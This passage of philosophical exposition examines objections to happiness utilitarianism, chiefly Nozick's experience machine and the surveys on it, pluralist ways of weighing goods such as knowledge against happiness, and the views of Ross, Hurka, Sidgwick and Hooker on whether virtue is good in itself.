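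Chappell argues that if someone who fully valued each person separately could still kill one to save five, then the killing isn't in itself a failure to respect separate persons. A critic will deny that someone who valued people this way could kill the one. Neither side can settle the question by describing what a good agent feels.

Nozick's point about compensation covers too many cases to be the independent reason that Chappell asks for. If a rescuer saves five strangers instead of David, David gets no compensation either, yet most people who condemn the surgeon approve of the rescuer. Singer and de Lazari-Radek note that taxing the rich to help the poor also imposes a cost on some people for the benefit of others. This is a good reply to Rawls, who favoured redistribution, but not to Nozick, who opposed such taxes. To condemn the surgeon and not the rescuer, critics need a principle that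 doesn't follow from the fact that people are separate, for example that harming someone is worse than failing to help.

So Chappell has a good answer to the charge that utilitarians must regard people as interchangeable containers. His argument in *Value Receptacles* doesn't show that the surgeon acts rightly, and he doesn't claim that it does. He says there that critics may still think the theory gives the wrong verdicts about acts.

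### People who might exist, and replacements

Chappell's version requires a separate desire for each person's welfare, but nobody can have such a desire for the welfare of someone they have never heard of. He answers that a general concern for unknown people can take the place of the particular concerns one would have if one knew them. This answer doesn't work for people who will exist only if someone decides to create them, because if they are never born, there is nobody to be concerned about.

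Chappell suggests that one can still have separate desires about possible children. One can want Bill to have a happy child and also want Max to have one, and if only Bill does, one can regret that Max didn't. A critic may say that this regret is really for Max. Indifference seems natural if the question is only whether the hundredth child born in 2500 will be a boy or a girl. Chappell isn't sure whether possible people are fungible, but says that if they are, that is a limit on every moral theory. The limit matters more for happiness utilitarians than for most, because they count the happiness of possible people as a reason to create them, and this reason can compete with the interests of existing people.

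Chappell discusses an example from Michael Otsuka in which someone can either help Jane, who already exists, or give a larger benefit to a future person. If the future person will be Jim in either case, Jim can complain when the help goes to Jane. But if the benefit would cause a different, happier person to be born instead of Jim, he has no complaint, since he couldn't have been better off. Otsuka concludes that helping Jane is easier to justify in the second case. Chappell agrees that there is a moral difference, but he thinks it may lie only in whether there is something to regret for Jim's sake.

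The conflict is sharpest when a new person would replace an existing one. Suppose Ann has 40 years left at 10 units of happiness a year, or 400 in all. Someone could kill her painlessly and create a person who will live 40 years at 11 a year, or 440. If nobody grieves or becomes afraid, happiness utilitarianism implies that the replacement is right. Grief and fear would nearly always reverse this result in real life, but they don't explain why the killing seems wrong even when it is secret and Ann has no family.

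Chappell suggests counting death as bad in itself when it cuts short a person's important plans and projects. If the loss of Ann's plans counts for more than 40 units, replacing her makes things worse. A preference utilitarian could count this loss, but a happiness utilitarian can't, because Ann never experiences it. Treating her welfare as a separate good makes her death a real loss, but the totals are still 400 and 440, so replacing her still produces more happiness.

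The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a more general view, that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things even when they could replace them with something somewhat better. *Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog essay that rejects this view, gives the example of a button that would replace your children or spouse with slightly better ones. According to the essay, Chappell considers Cohen's view the best objection to utilitarianism. Pressing the button may seem wrong partly because people owe something special to their own families, but replacing a stranger's child seems wrong too. If people have a reason to keep Ann that doesn't apply to her possible replacement, it can't come from how anyone's experiences feel, because the replacement's would be better.

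## Whether anything besides experience is good

Any reason to keep Ann that doesn't depend on how anyone feels would have to rest on some other good, and happiness utilitarians hold that there isn't one. The best-known argument against them, Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974), imagines a machine that stimulates a person's brain to produce any experience the person would like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. The person floats in a tank and believes that everything is really happening. In a 1989 version, the choice is for life. Friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines, and everyone else can plug in too, so nobody has to stay out to help others.

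Nozick expects most people to refuse to plug into the experience machine, for three reasons. They want to do things, not just to have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether someone who has spent years plugged in is brave or kind. And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people can construct. He then imagines machines that would satisfy some of these wants. A "transformation machine" would turn people into whoever they wished to be, and a "result machine" would bring about in the world whatever they would have brought about. He finds these disturbing too, because they would live people's lives for them.

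The argument runs as follows:

1. If only experience made a life good for the person living it, no life would be better for that person than one in the machine.
2. Some lives are better than one in the machine.
3. Therefore something besides experience makes a life good for the person living it.

People's refusals to enter the machine are meant to support step 2. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that these refusals can't prove it, since most people also care about wealth, and that doesn't make wealth good in itself. The refusals are evidence only if the value of reality is the best explanation for them.

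Staying out of the experience machine to help other people is no evidence that anything besides experience is good. A happiness utilitarian would normally do the same, because someone outside could persuade two other people to plug in and so produce more bliss than one person can feel. But if everyone could plug in and the machines needed no human upkeep, happiness utilitarians would have to welcome everyone doing so.

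### What people choose

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the question. His participants imagined a stranger telling them that their whole life had taken place in such a machine by mistake, and asking whether they wanted to be unplugged. In the version given to one group of 24 students, they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail. In another group's version, they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. A further group learned only that their real life was not at all like the one they knew.

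In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers asked students to choose between the machine and reality for a stranger called Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in each. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Boris will forget the choice, and Weijers told the students to ignore its effects on anyone else. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way, and put it to 81 people recruited online.

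| Who asked | Situation | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's machine | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven (2018) | A shorter version of Nozick's machine | 29% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life is in prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life is in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | Already inside, real life is simply different | 59% |
| Weijers | Boris, much happier in the machine | 55% |
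| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 10% |

Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven also offered people a pill that would give them pleasant experiences, and 53% accepted it. But the pill leaves people's view of the world intact, so those who accepted it were agreeing to have feelings that don't fit their situation without giving up reality.

Weijers concludes that his Boris story gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism. That seems too generous to hedonists. If only experience mattered to how good Boris's life is for him, everyone who followed the instructions should have chosen the machine, yet 45% gave up a great deal of his pleasure to keep him in reality. Choosing the machine doesn't make the other 55% hedonists, because, as Rowland points out, someone who values both reality and pleasure would choose it if the difference in pleasure were large enough. Most people would rather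 plug in than live a wretched and lonely life, but this doesn't commit them to thinking reality is worthless.

Rowland's version removes the difference in pleasure, but he offered only two answers, so a hedonist who thought the two lives equally good could not say so. He replies that participants also explained their choices, and that only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. A second problem is harder to avoid. Suppose someone is 99% sure that hedonism is true, and thinks there is a 1% chance that contact with reality adds some value, v. Choosing reality has an expected gain of 0.01v and involves no loss of pleasure, so this person should choose it, as a convinced pluralist would. Philosophers call this the freebie problem. The 90% who chose reality could therefore include many people who are almost sure that hedonism is true, although most of the written explanations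 did say that reality matters in itself.

Asking people to rate a life avoids the forced choice. In studies by Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron, participants read about a cheerful man and then learned that his family and friends secretly despised him. Their ratings depended mostly on how he felt, but the deception lowered ratings of whether he had a "good life" more than ratings of whether he was happy. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues described a painter and varied how happy he was, whether he had wanted to be a painter and how successful he became. All three affected judgments of how well his life went for him, and happiness had an especially strong effect. So most people seem to be pluralists who give happiness a large weight.

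### What attachment can explain

De Brigard attributes people's refusals to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. This would explain why most people outside the machine want to stay out, while about half or more of those who imagine being inside want to stay in. His groups were small, and a 50% result from 24 people could easily have been 30% or 70% in a larger sample. But Basil Smith asked a similar question of a broader range of people than students and found that 71% would stay in.

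Weijers's experiments give a rough idea of how much attachment explains. Choosing for Boris instead of oneself raised the share choosing the machine by 12 percentage points, and giving Boris a past divided between machine and reality raised it by another 12. Rewriting the story to remove distractions, such as the fear that the machine would break down, added a further 16 points. In his test of Nozick's original story, about a third of those who refused gave reasons that the story had ruled out. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested philosophers on several versions and found that they do little better.

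Attachment to family and friends also affects whether people accept the machine. In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers asked 140 people about a machine that would give them the experience of being with improved versions of everyone they love, and 42% thought it best for themselves to accept. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and would never be in touch again, and 68% of them accepted.

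More people chose reality in De Brigard's Monaco group, where it was pleasant, than in his prison group. Attachment can't explain this difference, because everyone in both groups imagined already being in the machine. It can't explain Rowland's result either, since the participants had no ties to Boris and Boris was equally used to both lives.

It is also unclear whether attachment to particular people is a bias. A man who understands what the machine offers may still refuse it because he cares about his wife, and the machine would give him only the experience of her company. Calling this a bias assumes that her being real adds nothing to his life, and the hedonist needs to argue for that assumption. By contrast, someone who wants to stay in the machine only out of habit would want to stay out if they had started outside, so their preference is not evidence about which life is better.

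### Choosing less happiness

The experience machine is hypothetical, but people often face real choices between happiness and other things. In 2012 the economists Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones published surveys of 2,699 people, including patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room and students at Cornell University. Participants compared pairs of options, such as a job paying $80,000 that allowed seven and a half hours' sleep and one paying $140,000 that allowed six. They said which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier.

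The two answers agreed 83% of the time on average, so people chose the option they expected to make them less happy about one time in six. These exceptions were systematic, since people's choices also depended on how much purpose, control over their lives and social status they expected, and on how happy their families would be. The choices were hypothetical, but in 2014 the same economists reported a survey of 561 American medical students who had just ranked the hospitals where they wanted to train, a real decision with large consequences. The students weighted features such as prestige differently when ranking hospitals than when predicting their own happiness.

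A happiness utilitarian can accept much of this. A parent who gives up happiness for the family may increase total happiness. A sense of purpose may be a pleasant feeling that people don't count when a survey asks about happiness. People also choose things that are bad for them. But mistaken predictions don't explain the choices in these surveys, because people chose options that they themselves predicted would make them less happy. The surveys are good evidence that people want things besides their own happiness, and weaker evidence that those things are good.

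### Explaining the intuitions away

Hedonists have a more general reply. Singer and de Lazari-Radek discuss two lives that feel exactly the same, one full of real discoveries and real love, the other spent in a machine. They accept that most people think the real life is better, but suggest that these people are making a moral judgment. People admire the real life more because it does some good for others, while the life in the machine does none, and they wrongly conclude that the real life is also better for the person who lives it.

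The pluralist can test this explanation by removing the moral difference. Suppose the scientist in the real life makes her discoveries alone, and a fire destroys her papers on the day she dies, so nobody else benefits. If her life still seems better for her than the same experiences in a tank, admiration for helping others isn't the explanation. Singer and de Lazari-Radek could answer that intuitions form in ordinary life, where discoveries usually help someone, and don't adjust to such an odd case. That may be true, but the same doubt would then apply to many of the intuitions that support utilitarianism, which also come from odd cases.

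Roger Crisp offers another explanation. People who aim directly at pleasure tend to miss it, while those who care about a game or a friendship for its own sake enjoy it more. So even if pleasure is the only good, it is useful to believe that other things are good too. This shows how the belief could arise if hedonism were true, but it would arise equally if friendship were good in itself, so the explanation helps only someone who already has a strong case for hedonism.

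Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, tries to supply that case:

1. If something could benefit people without affecting their experiences, it could do so after they died.
2. Nothing can benefit people after they die.
3. Therefore nothing can benefit people without affecting their experiences.

Vincent van Gogh became very famous after his death, yet most people still think he had an unfortunate life. Bramble admits that his fame might have benefited him slightly, but sees no principled reason why such benefits should always be slight. The pluralist can accept this and reject the argument's other premise. Fame can grow after death, but a dead person can't understand anything or be anyone's companion. So if the goods in question are knowledge and friendship, they would stop at death even if they didn't consist in experiences.

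Bramble has shown at most that benefits must affect experience. He assumes that they must do so through pleasure and pain. In *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?*, van der Deijl (2018) disagrees, because he thinks novelty, compassion and a sense of understanding oneself can make an experience more valuable than its pleasantness alone would, provided the person enjoys it. He discusses a viewer of Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage* who is glad of the experience but wouldn't call it pleasurable. The experience machine is no objection to this view, since a good enough machine could supply all these experiences. But the view is still incompatible with happiness utilitarianism, whose formula for total happiness includes only hedonic tone.

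### How several goods can be ranked

Brad Hooker lists friendship, achievement, knowledge and autonomy as goods alongside pleasure. Anyone who accepts several goods has to explain how they combine. Suppose Dora can spend five years either running a beach bar or working in an archive, where she would find out why a local mine collapsed. The bar would give her 60 units of happiness and 2 of knowledge, and the archive 50 and 6. She would enjoy the little she learned at the bar, but she would find the archive research tedious, and her happiness in those years would come from evenings with friends.

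**Weighted sum.** If a unit of knowledge is worth w units of happiness, the value of an option is

V = happiness + w × knowledge

If w is 3, the archive scores higher, 68 to 66. Rowland thinks that many people give pleasure more weight than any other good, which would mean a low value for w. Using such a weight makes the goods commensurable, so the theory has every problem about units that happiness has, plus the problem of measuring knowledge.

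**Strict priority** means that one good comes first and the other only breaks ties. Ross ranked virtue above pleasure in this way. If knowledge comes first, Dora should choose the archive, even if it gave her 5 units of happiness instead of 50.

**One good as a condition of another.** On van der Deijl's view, other features of an experience count only if the person enjoys it. If the same is true of knowledge, Dora's research adds nothing, and the bar comes out ahead, 66 to 50. Conversely, Fanciullo (2020) describes an "objective hedonism" on which a pleasure is worth more if its object is worth enjoying.

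**Value in the whole.** G. E. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that a beautiful object and mere awareness each have little value alone, but that awareness of a beautiful object has great value. Nozick's example is a life that improves over time, and he thinks most people would give up a little happiness to have one. If Dora's father died in the mine and she has wondered about it since childhood, finding the answer might complete her life in a way that adds value. This value would depend on her childhood as well as the archive, so nobody could calculate it from the five years alone.

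**No complete ranking.** Perhaps one option is better than another only if it has at least as much of every good and more of at least one. Then neither the bar nor the archive is better, because the bar has more happiness and the archive has more knowledge. They aren't equally good either. If they were, improving the bar by raising Dora's happiness there to 61 units would make it better than the archive. But the archive would still have more knowledge, so the improved bar wouldn't be better.

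| | Bar | Archive | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness alone | 60 | 50 | Bar |
| Weighted sum, w = 3 | 66 | 68 | Archive |
| Knowledge first | 2 | 6 | Archive |
| Knowledge counts only if enjoyed | 66 | 50 | Bar |
| No complete ranking | 60 and 2 | 50 and 6 | Neither |

Accepting that knowledge is good therefore settles very little about what Dora should do, because two people can agree on which things are good and still disagree about most choices.

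### Goods that benefit nobody

The experiments with Boris were about what would be best for him. Other goods, if they exist, make the world better without benefiting anyone. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody will ever see, one as beautiful as possible and the other a heap of filth, and thought it better that the beautiful one exist. Sidgwick had denied that anything could be good apart from consciousness, and Moore later doubted that beauty has value if nobody is aware of it.

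The distinction matters for how far a theory departs from utilitarianism. Let gᵢ be everything that is good for person i, which may include knowledge and friendship as well as happiness, and let B be the value of goods that benefit nobody. The value of an outcome is then

V = Σᵢ gᵢ + B

A theory that sets B at zero counts only what is good for individuals, and many philosophers still call it utilitarian. If B can be above zero, it may be right to make everyone worse off. Suppose that sealing a painted cave forever would preserve it, but would lower the well-being of each of a town's 1,000 people by one unit. If the unseen paintings are worth more than 1,000 units, the town should seal the cave, even though everyone would be worse off.

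Bramble's argument about death doesn't apply to the cave, because it concerns only benefits to people. Someone could accept hedonism about what is good for a person and still think the beautiful world is better than the ugly one. The experience machine doesn't show that anything impersonal is good either. K. Inglis came closer to testing this in 2021 at a Chinese university, when she asked whether a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine providing constant pure pleasure would be a good one to aim for. Only 5.3% said yes. But a constant heroin-like high leaves out friendship and knowledge, so the result doesn't show whether respondents thought the future lacked an impersonal good or thought the beings in it were missing out.

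### Whether adding goods leaves a theory empty

Hoel objects in The Intrinsic Perspective that utilitarians avoid bad verdicts by adding other goods to their theory, perhaps "two cups of meaning to one cup of happiness". He compares this to Ptolemy, who kept the earth at the centre of the heavens by adding epicycles, smaller circles that the planets traced as they orbited. Hoel says any theory can, with enough additions, match whatever it is supposed to describe.

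Some of Hoel's examples are limits on what people may do to produce value, not additional goods. One is the rule that doing harm is worse than allowing it. Without such rules, adding more goods doesn't avoid every bad verdict. A surgeon who kills one patient to save five usually produces more friendship and knowledge as well as more happiness, so killing still has the higher weighted sum of all three. Using a weighted sum also implies that enough hiccups are worse than a shark attack, provided each hiccup makes things worse by the same amount. A theory with these consequences isn't empty, though Hoel would reject it for other reasons.

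A pluralist theory rules out more if it fixes the weights. Suppose the pluralist thinks Dora should choose the archive. Then 50 + 6w must be greater than 60 + 2w, so w is more than 2.5. Suppose Ben has a similar choice between 40 units of happiness with 2 of knowledge and 30 units of happiness with 5 of knowledge, and the pluralist thinks he should choose the happier option. Then 40 + 2w must be greater than 30 + 5w, so w is less than about 3.3. Each judgment narrows the range, and a third could contradict the first two, in which case the pluralist has to give up a judgment or the theory. Hoel's charge is fair against someone who chooses a new weight for every case, because that person never faces this problem.

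Without weights, a pluralist can still reject any option that is worse in every respect, such as a job that would give Dora 40 units of happiness and 1 of knowledge. But this rules out less as the list grows. If two options differ in n goods, and each good is equally likely to favour either option independently of the others, the chance that one option is better in all of them is

1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹

A theory with one good can rank every pair of options. A theory that lists several goods without weights can rank a pair only when one option is better on every good. If the goods vary independently, that is true of half of all pairs with two goods, one in 16 with five, and one in 512 with ten. Real goods tend to go together, since people with friends are usually happier, so the true figures would be higher. Even so, a long list with no weights gives almost no guidance in hard cases.

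Hoel's comparison also suggests that the additions serve only to save the theory. That suspicion is reasonable when a utilitarian adds a good only after meeting a counterexample, but less so for knowledge and friendship, which people valued long before anyone proposed adding up happiness. Hoel thinks goods differ in kind, so he can hardly object to a theory for recognising more than one. He objects to adding them together, which a pluralist who accepts strict priority or an incomplete ranking doesn't do.

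## Virtue as a good in itself

Honest, brave and kind people usually make others happier, and happiness utilitarians value good character for that reason. Many philosophers have claimed that good character and good motives have value beyond the happiness they cause. Shaver (2008), in *Sidgwick on Virtue*, names six philosophers of Sidgwick's time and after who thought virtue the most important good of all, though they didn't all mean the same thing by "virtue". One of them, the Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross, meant mainly the desires to do one's duty, to bring about something good, and to give others pleasure or spare them pain. Ross held that an act's motive alone determines whether it is virtuous but has no bearing on whether it is right, so a prosecutor who brings a guilty man to trial out of malice may do the right thing from a bad motive.

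### Ross's two worlds

In *The Right and the Good* (1930), Ross asks readers to imagine two worlds with equal amounts of pleasure, one where everybody is thoroughly virtuous and one where everybody is highly vicious. If pleasure were the only good, the two worlds would be equally good, which Ross thought plainly false.

A hedonist may object that virtuous people would make one another happier, so the amounts of pleasure couldn't be equal. Ross answered that much pleasure and pain has natural causes. If kindness adds 1,000 units of happiness to the virtuous world, we can suppose that more disease takes 1,000 away.

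Shaver says that, in his experience, at most half of people agree with Ross about the two worlds. Those who agree may find it hard to imagine virtue making no difference to happiness, because it is normally so useful. To weaken the intuition, Shaver imagines that he could write an inspiring book of moral philosophy that would lead people to do out of duty exactly what they would otherwise have done out of self-interest. The book would increase virtue without changing anyone's happiness, and many people think it doesn't matter whether he writes it.

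Ross's test also has the freebie problem of Rowland's version of the experience machine, because one can prefer the virtuous world without giving up any pleasure. A better test would compare a more virtuous world with a happier one. Sidgwick wrote that he would not think it right to make people more moral if he clearly foresaw that this would make them less happy. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall replied by asking readers whether they could accept that. Someone who thinks virtue is one good among several could agree with Sidgwick when the loss of happiness is large and disagree when it is tiny.

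### Ranking virtue above pleasure

Ross went further than his two worlds required. He listed virtue, knowledge, pleasure and justice (by which he meant happiness in proportion to merit) as goods in themselves, and made virtue strongly superior to pleasure. Skelton (2024), in *Heterarchy and Hierarchy in Ross’s Theories of the Right and the Good*, finds two arguments for it:

- **Duty.** People often feel that they have a duty to become morally better, but they rarely if ever feel a duty to get pleasure for themselves. Skelton replies that Ross never explains how this would make virtue infinitely better. Someone with no duty to seek her own pleasure could still think that a great deal of pleasure outweighs a little virtue.
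- **Cruelty.** If pleasure and virtue could be traded at some rate, a sufficiently intense pleasure in cruelty would be good on the whole, and Ross thought this impossible. Skelton replies that some slightly vicious pleasures do seem good on the whole, such as laughing at somebody's minor misfortune. To avoid approving of serious cruelty, one could say that each extra unit of intensity adds less value than the one before, until further units add none.

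The ranking also has consequences that are hard to accept. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, points out that on this ranking a virtuous person in unremitting agony would have an overwhelmingly good life, and that the life would be worse if the person were slightly less virtuous but ecstatically happy. In Skelton's example, a philanthropist can prevent a great deal of suffering by befriending some very rich people and persuading them to give away much of their money, but their company would make the philanthropist's character slightly worse. Ross's ranking implies that the change in character matters more than all the suffering, whereas Skelton thinks it far from obvious that befriending them would be wrong. Ross's theory of duty is more flexible, because any duty, even the duty to keep a promise, can give way when enough is at stake.

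In *The Nature of Goodness*, Ross (1939) withdrew his earlier claim that virtue lies higher than pleasure on the same scale. If they shared a scale, he argued, enough pleasure for enough people would counterbalance a little virtue, and he could not believe that it would. This isn't a good reason, because Ross assumed that anything that can be ranked can be added up, and the ranking of shark attacks and hiccups is a counterexample.

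Ross now distinguished two senses of "good". Virtue, careful thinking and artistic creation are good because they deserve admiration, and anyone who has them is to that extent a good person. Pleasure is never good in this sense, since nobody is admirable merely for enjoying something. Another person's innocent pleasure is good only in the sense that it is right to feel satisfaction in it. From a person's own point of view, his pleasure isn't good in either sense, because there is nothing morally fitting about being satisfied with it. Ross thought Bentham had missed this because he was arguing against egoists. They held that each person has a duty to pursue his own pleasure, and Bentham extended this duty to everyone's pleasure without asking whether it was a duty in the first place.

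This later view leaves no single total for everyone to maximise. Suppose Ann can have 9 units of pleasure herself or give Ben 5. A happiness utilitarian tells her to keep the 9. In Ross's later view, only Ben's 5 give her a duty, but if Ben were choosing between the same outcomes, only Ann's 9 would give him one. Skelton objects that Ross treats pain the same way. Ross says that people are never conscious of a duty to avoid pain for themselves, yet someone who lets himself suffer severely for no reason seems to be doing something wrong.

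The two senses of "good" also don't explain why virtue should take priority over pleasure. Ross claims only that we are "still free to believe" that it does. As David Phillips points out, if virtue and pleasure aren't comparable in goodness, it is hard to see why the duty to produce virtue should always take priority.

### Hurka's rules

Thomas Hurka's book *Virtue, Vice, and Value* (2001) gives virtue a more modest value and explains why certain attitudes are virtues. Hurka (2010), in *Right Act, Virtuous Motive*, summarises the account. It starts with some goods and evils that don't depend on virtue. If pleasure is the only such good and pain the only such evil, the rules are as follows:

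1. Pleasure is good and pain is bad.
2. Loving something good for itself is good. Benevolence is an example, because a benevolent person wants others to have pleasure.
3. Hating something good for itself is bad. An envious person is pained by someone else's pleasure.
4. Loving something bad for itself is bad. A malicious person enjoys someone else's pain.
5. Hating something bad for itself is good. A compassionate person is pained by someone else's pain and wants it to stop.

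The rules also apply to the attitudes themselves. Compassion is good, so admiring it is good, and malice is bad, so being ashamed of one's malice is good.

Ideally, the strength of an attitude matches the value of its object, so a person wants a pleasure ten times as much if it is ten times as great. Small departures from this aren't vices, but large ones are, and Hurka explains selfishness this way. Someone who cares 30% more about her own good than about other people's would rather have 9 units herself than give 10 to someone else, because her 9 matter to her as much as 11.7 of theirs. But she would give up 7 so that someone else could have 10, because her 7 matter to her only as much as 9.1 of theirs.

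Hurka adds that an attitude always has less value than its object. Virtue can still sometimes outweigh pleasure. If an attitude can have up to half the value of its object, for example, then pursuing 10 units of pleasure for someone else can be worth 5 units in itself, which is more than 1 unit of pleasure for oneself.

Hurka's rules change how a torturer's enjoyment counts. Suppose a victim's pain is worth −10 and the torturer's pleasure in it is worth +3. For a happiness utilitarian the total is −7, so the torture is less bad than if the torturer had felt nothing. Hurka agrees that the pleasure is good as pleasure but thinks it is also bad as malice. If the malice is worth −4, the total is −11, so the enjoyment makes things worse. He accepts that intense pleasure in someone's mild distress, as when people laugh at a slightly cruel joke, can be good on balance.

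### Compassion for a person in pain

Suppose Ann spends an evening in pain, at −10. Ben sits with her but can do nothing to help, and his compassion makes his evening unpleasant, at −2. Hurka would count this −2, but would also count the compassion as good in itself, say at +4. The table compares this evening with two others and leaves out any badness that indifference itself may have.

| | Ann is well, Ben thinks of other things | Ann is in pain, Ben is indifferent | Ann is in pain, Ben is compassionate |
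|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness utilitarianism | 0 | −10 | −12 |
| Hurka | 0 | −10 | −8 |
| Ross in 1930: virtue first | no virtue, 0 | no virtue, −10 | some virtue, −12 |

A happiness utilitarian has to say that Ben's compassion makes the evening worse, unless it comforts Ann or makes him more helpful later. This case is a better argument for the value of virtue than Ross's two worlds, because here compassion reduces happiness. Someone who is almost sure that hedonism is true would prefer Ben to be indifferent, so anyone who prefers him to be compassionate must give virtue more than negligible weight.

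The example also raises the question of whether it could be good to create suffering so that compassion can exist. Hurka thinks pain and compassion for it can't together be better than having neither, which fits the figures, since −8 is less than 0. Moore (1903), in *The Ideal*, counted compassion among the things that are great goods on the whole despite containing something bad. But he was judging the compassionate state of mind, which may be very good even if the pain and the compassion together make the world worse.

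In Ross's 1930 ranking, no amount of pain can outweigh any amount of virtue, so the evening with compassion is better than the one in which Ann is well. He could still condemn someone who made Ann ill to bring out Ben's compassion, since he thought it vicious to want another person's pain and recognised a duty not to harm others. But if Ann simply falls ill, nobody has done anything vicious, and the ranking implies that her illness is a good thing.

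In the 1939 lecture, Ross says that satisfaction in someone's pleasure has the same moral worth as dissatisfaction at their pain. So if Ben would have been glad that Ann was well, the evening when she is well contains as much virtue as the evening when she is in pain, and her pain makes the second evening worse. But people tend to notice a friend's illness more than their health. If Ben isn't thinking about Ann when she is well, Ross would have to find the virtue in Ben's caring character, even when he isn't feeling or doing anything. Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, denied that a disposition has any value apart from the acts and feelings it produces and their consequences.

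Hurka's limit has a gap too, if we add up the value of different people's attitudes. It compares one attitude with one object. If six friends each feel what Ben feels, the total is

−10 + 6 × (4 − 2) = +2

which is better than an ordinary evening with Ann in good health. To avoid this, the limit has to apply to everyone's compassion for Ann taken together. The sixth friend's compassion would then be worth less than the first's, although it may be exactly the same feeling. Hurka could also point out that if Ann were enjoying herself, her friends' gladness would be virtuous as well, and that would be better than any number of friends pitying her.

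### Virtue as a part of happiness or a means to it

Mill agreed that some people want virtue for its own sake. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* he compared virtue to money. People first want money for what it can buy, but some come to want it for itself, and then having it is part of what makes them happy. Similarly, people first value virtue because it leads to pleasure and protects them from pain, and later they enjoy being virtuous and feel bad when they fall short. Mill called happiness "a concrete whole" and thought virtue becomes part of it for such people. He wanted utilitarians to encourage this, because the love of money often makes people harmful to others, whereas the love of virtue makes them useful.

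If Mill means that virtuous people enjoy their virtue, a happiness utilitarian can count that enjoyment, just like a miser's enjoyment of gold. But this gives no value to Ben's compassion, which Ben doesn't enjoy, and it can't distinguish between Ross's two worlds. If Mill means instead that virtue counts even when nobody enjoys it, he has added a second good to happiness.

Other consequentialists define the virtues by their effects. In *Uneasy Virtue* (2001), the philosopher Julia Driver argued that a virtue is a character trait that systematically produces good consequences. Such a trait doesn't require good motives or even true beliefs. She thinks that modest people underestimate themselves, but that modesty is still a virtue because it reduces envy and rivalry. Her account can explain why we admire Ben, since compassion usually leads people to help, but it doesn't imply that his feeling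 makes this particular evening better.

Defining virtues by their effects also makes them depend on circumstances. Ross asked hedonists what they would say if the laws of nature made a life of cruelty and careless opinions the most pleasant one. On Driver's definition, cruelty would be a virtue if it systematically did good. A defender can reply that our horror of cruelty developed in a world where cruelty does great harm, so our reaction is a poor guide to a world where cruelty doesn't.

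### Sidgwick's circle

Sidgwick argued that anyone who says that virtue is the only ultimate good is reasoning in a circle:

1. Courage, generosity and frugality are virtues only up to a point. Beyond it they become foolhardiness, extravagance and meanness, and people decide where that point lies partly by asking what is good for people.
2. The only virtues that can never be excessive are wisdom, benevolence and, in a sense, justice.
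3. Wisdom is insight into what is good, benevolence is doing good to others, and justice is distributing good impartially.
4. So nobody can say what virtue is without already knowing what is good, and the answer "virtue" doesn't help.

For example, two people on an island might want only to give each other what is good. If benevolence is the only good, each can only wish for the other to be benevolent, and neither has anything to give.

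Sidgwick considered the reply that virtue is simply the will to do whatever one judges to be right, which a person can have without knowing what is good. As Shaver explains, Sidgwick objected that such a person must still find out which acts are right, which requires knowing what else is good. He also thought that people sometimes ought not to do what they believe is right, as when acting on a sincere belief would lead to disaster.

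The argument works only against people who think that virtue is the sole good. As Shaver points out, Ross and most other defenders of virtue don't think this, and Hurka's rules need another good to start from. Sidgwick eventually recognised that he needed other arguments. He claimed that when we reflect calmly, we can justify the importance we give to virtue only by its contribution to happiness. He added that when devotion to virtue becomes so fanatical that it makes people less happy, most of us will agree that happiness should decide how far to take it. Shaver replies that this would show at most that virtue is a lesser good than happiness, not that it has no value of its own.

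Sidgwick accepted that people who care about virtue for its own sake tend to be happier than people who aim only at happiness. This could be true whether or not virtue is good in itself, and the same goes for Crisp's similar point about friendship.

Sidgwick also demanded that anyone who adds other goods to happiness provide a common standard for comparing them, and said he could neither find nor construct one. Hurka's limit meets this demand only in part. Under it, compassion for a pain of 10 is worth less than 10, but the limit does not determine whether it is worth 4 or 1, and a decision that gives up some happiness may depend on the difference.

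### Whether virtue is good for the virtuous

Virtue might make the world better without benefiting the person who has it. Sidgwick wrote that hardly anyone would call a martyr's time under torture desirable in itself. Ross can agree, since he claims that the martyr is admirable, not that the martyr is well off.

In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker tests each good on his list, such as friendship or knowledge, by imagining two lives that are as similar as possible except that one contains more of that good, and asking which is better for the person living it. He finds no obvious answer for living morally, so he uses what he calls the sympathy test. People feel sorry for someone who has no friends, or who never achieves anything, unless that person has more of the other goods to make up for it. But they don't feel sorry for someone merely because he fails to live a morally good life. Hooker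 tentatively concludes that, deep down, they don't think living morally is itself a benefit.

Hooker admits that people may have other reasons for not feeling sorry for wrongdoers, such as a belief that they deserve a worse life. He answers that people sometimes feel sorry for those they love while blaming them. But this answer could count against his conclusion. A mother whose son has become a contented swindler may feel sorry for him as well as for his victims. If so, the test suggests that she thinks he is missing something. Hooker also says that living morally is a significant achievement, so even on his view a moral life benefits the person who lives it. *Virtue is a Great Moral Good* defends the Aristotelian view that virtue contributes to a person's welfare but that its value can't be reduced to that contribution.

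People seem to connect morality with happiness itself. In 2011 Jonathan Phillips, Luke Misenheimer and Joshua Knobe described a woman who enjoys her days and is satisfied with her life. In one version she is a devoted mother, and in another she spends her time pursuing celebrities and parties. Her feelings were the same in both, but people were less willing to call her happy in the second. When she felt bad instead, the kind of life she led made no comparable difference to whether people called her unhappy.

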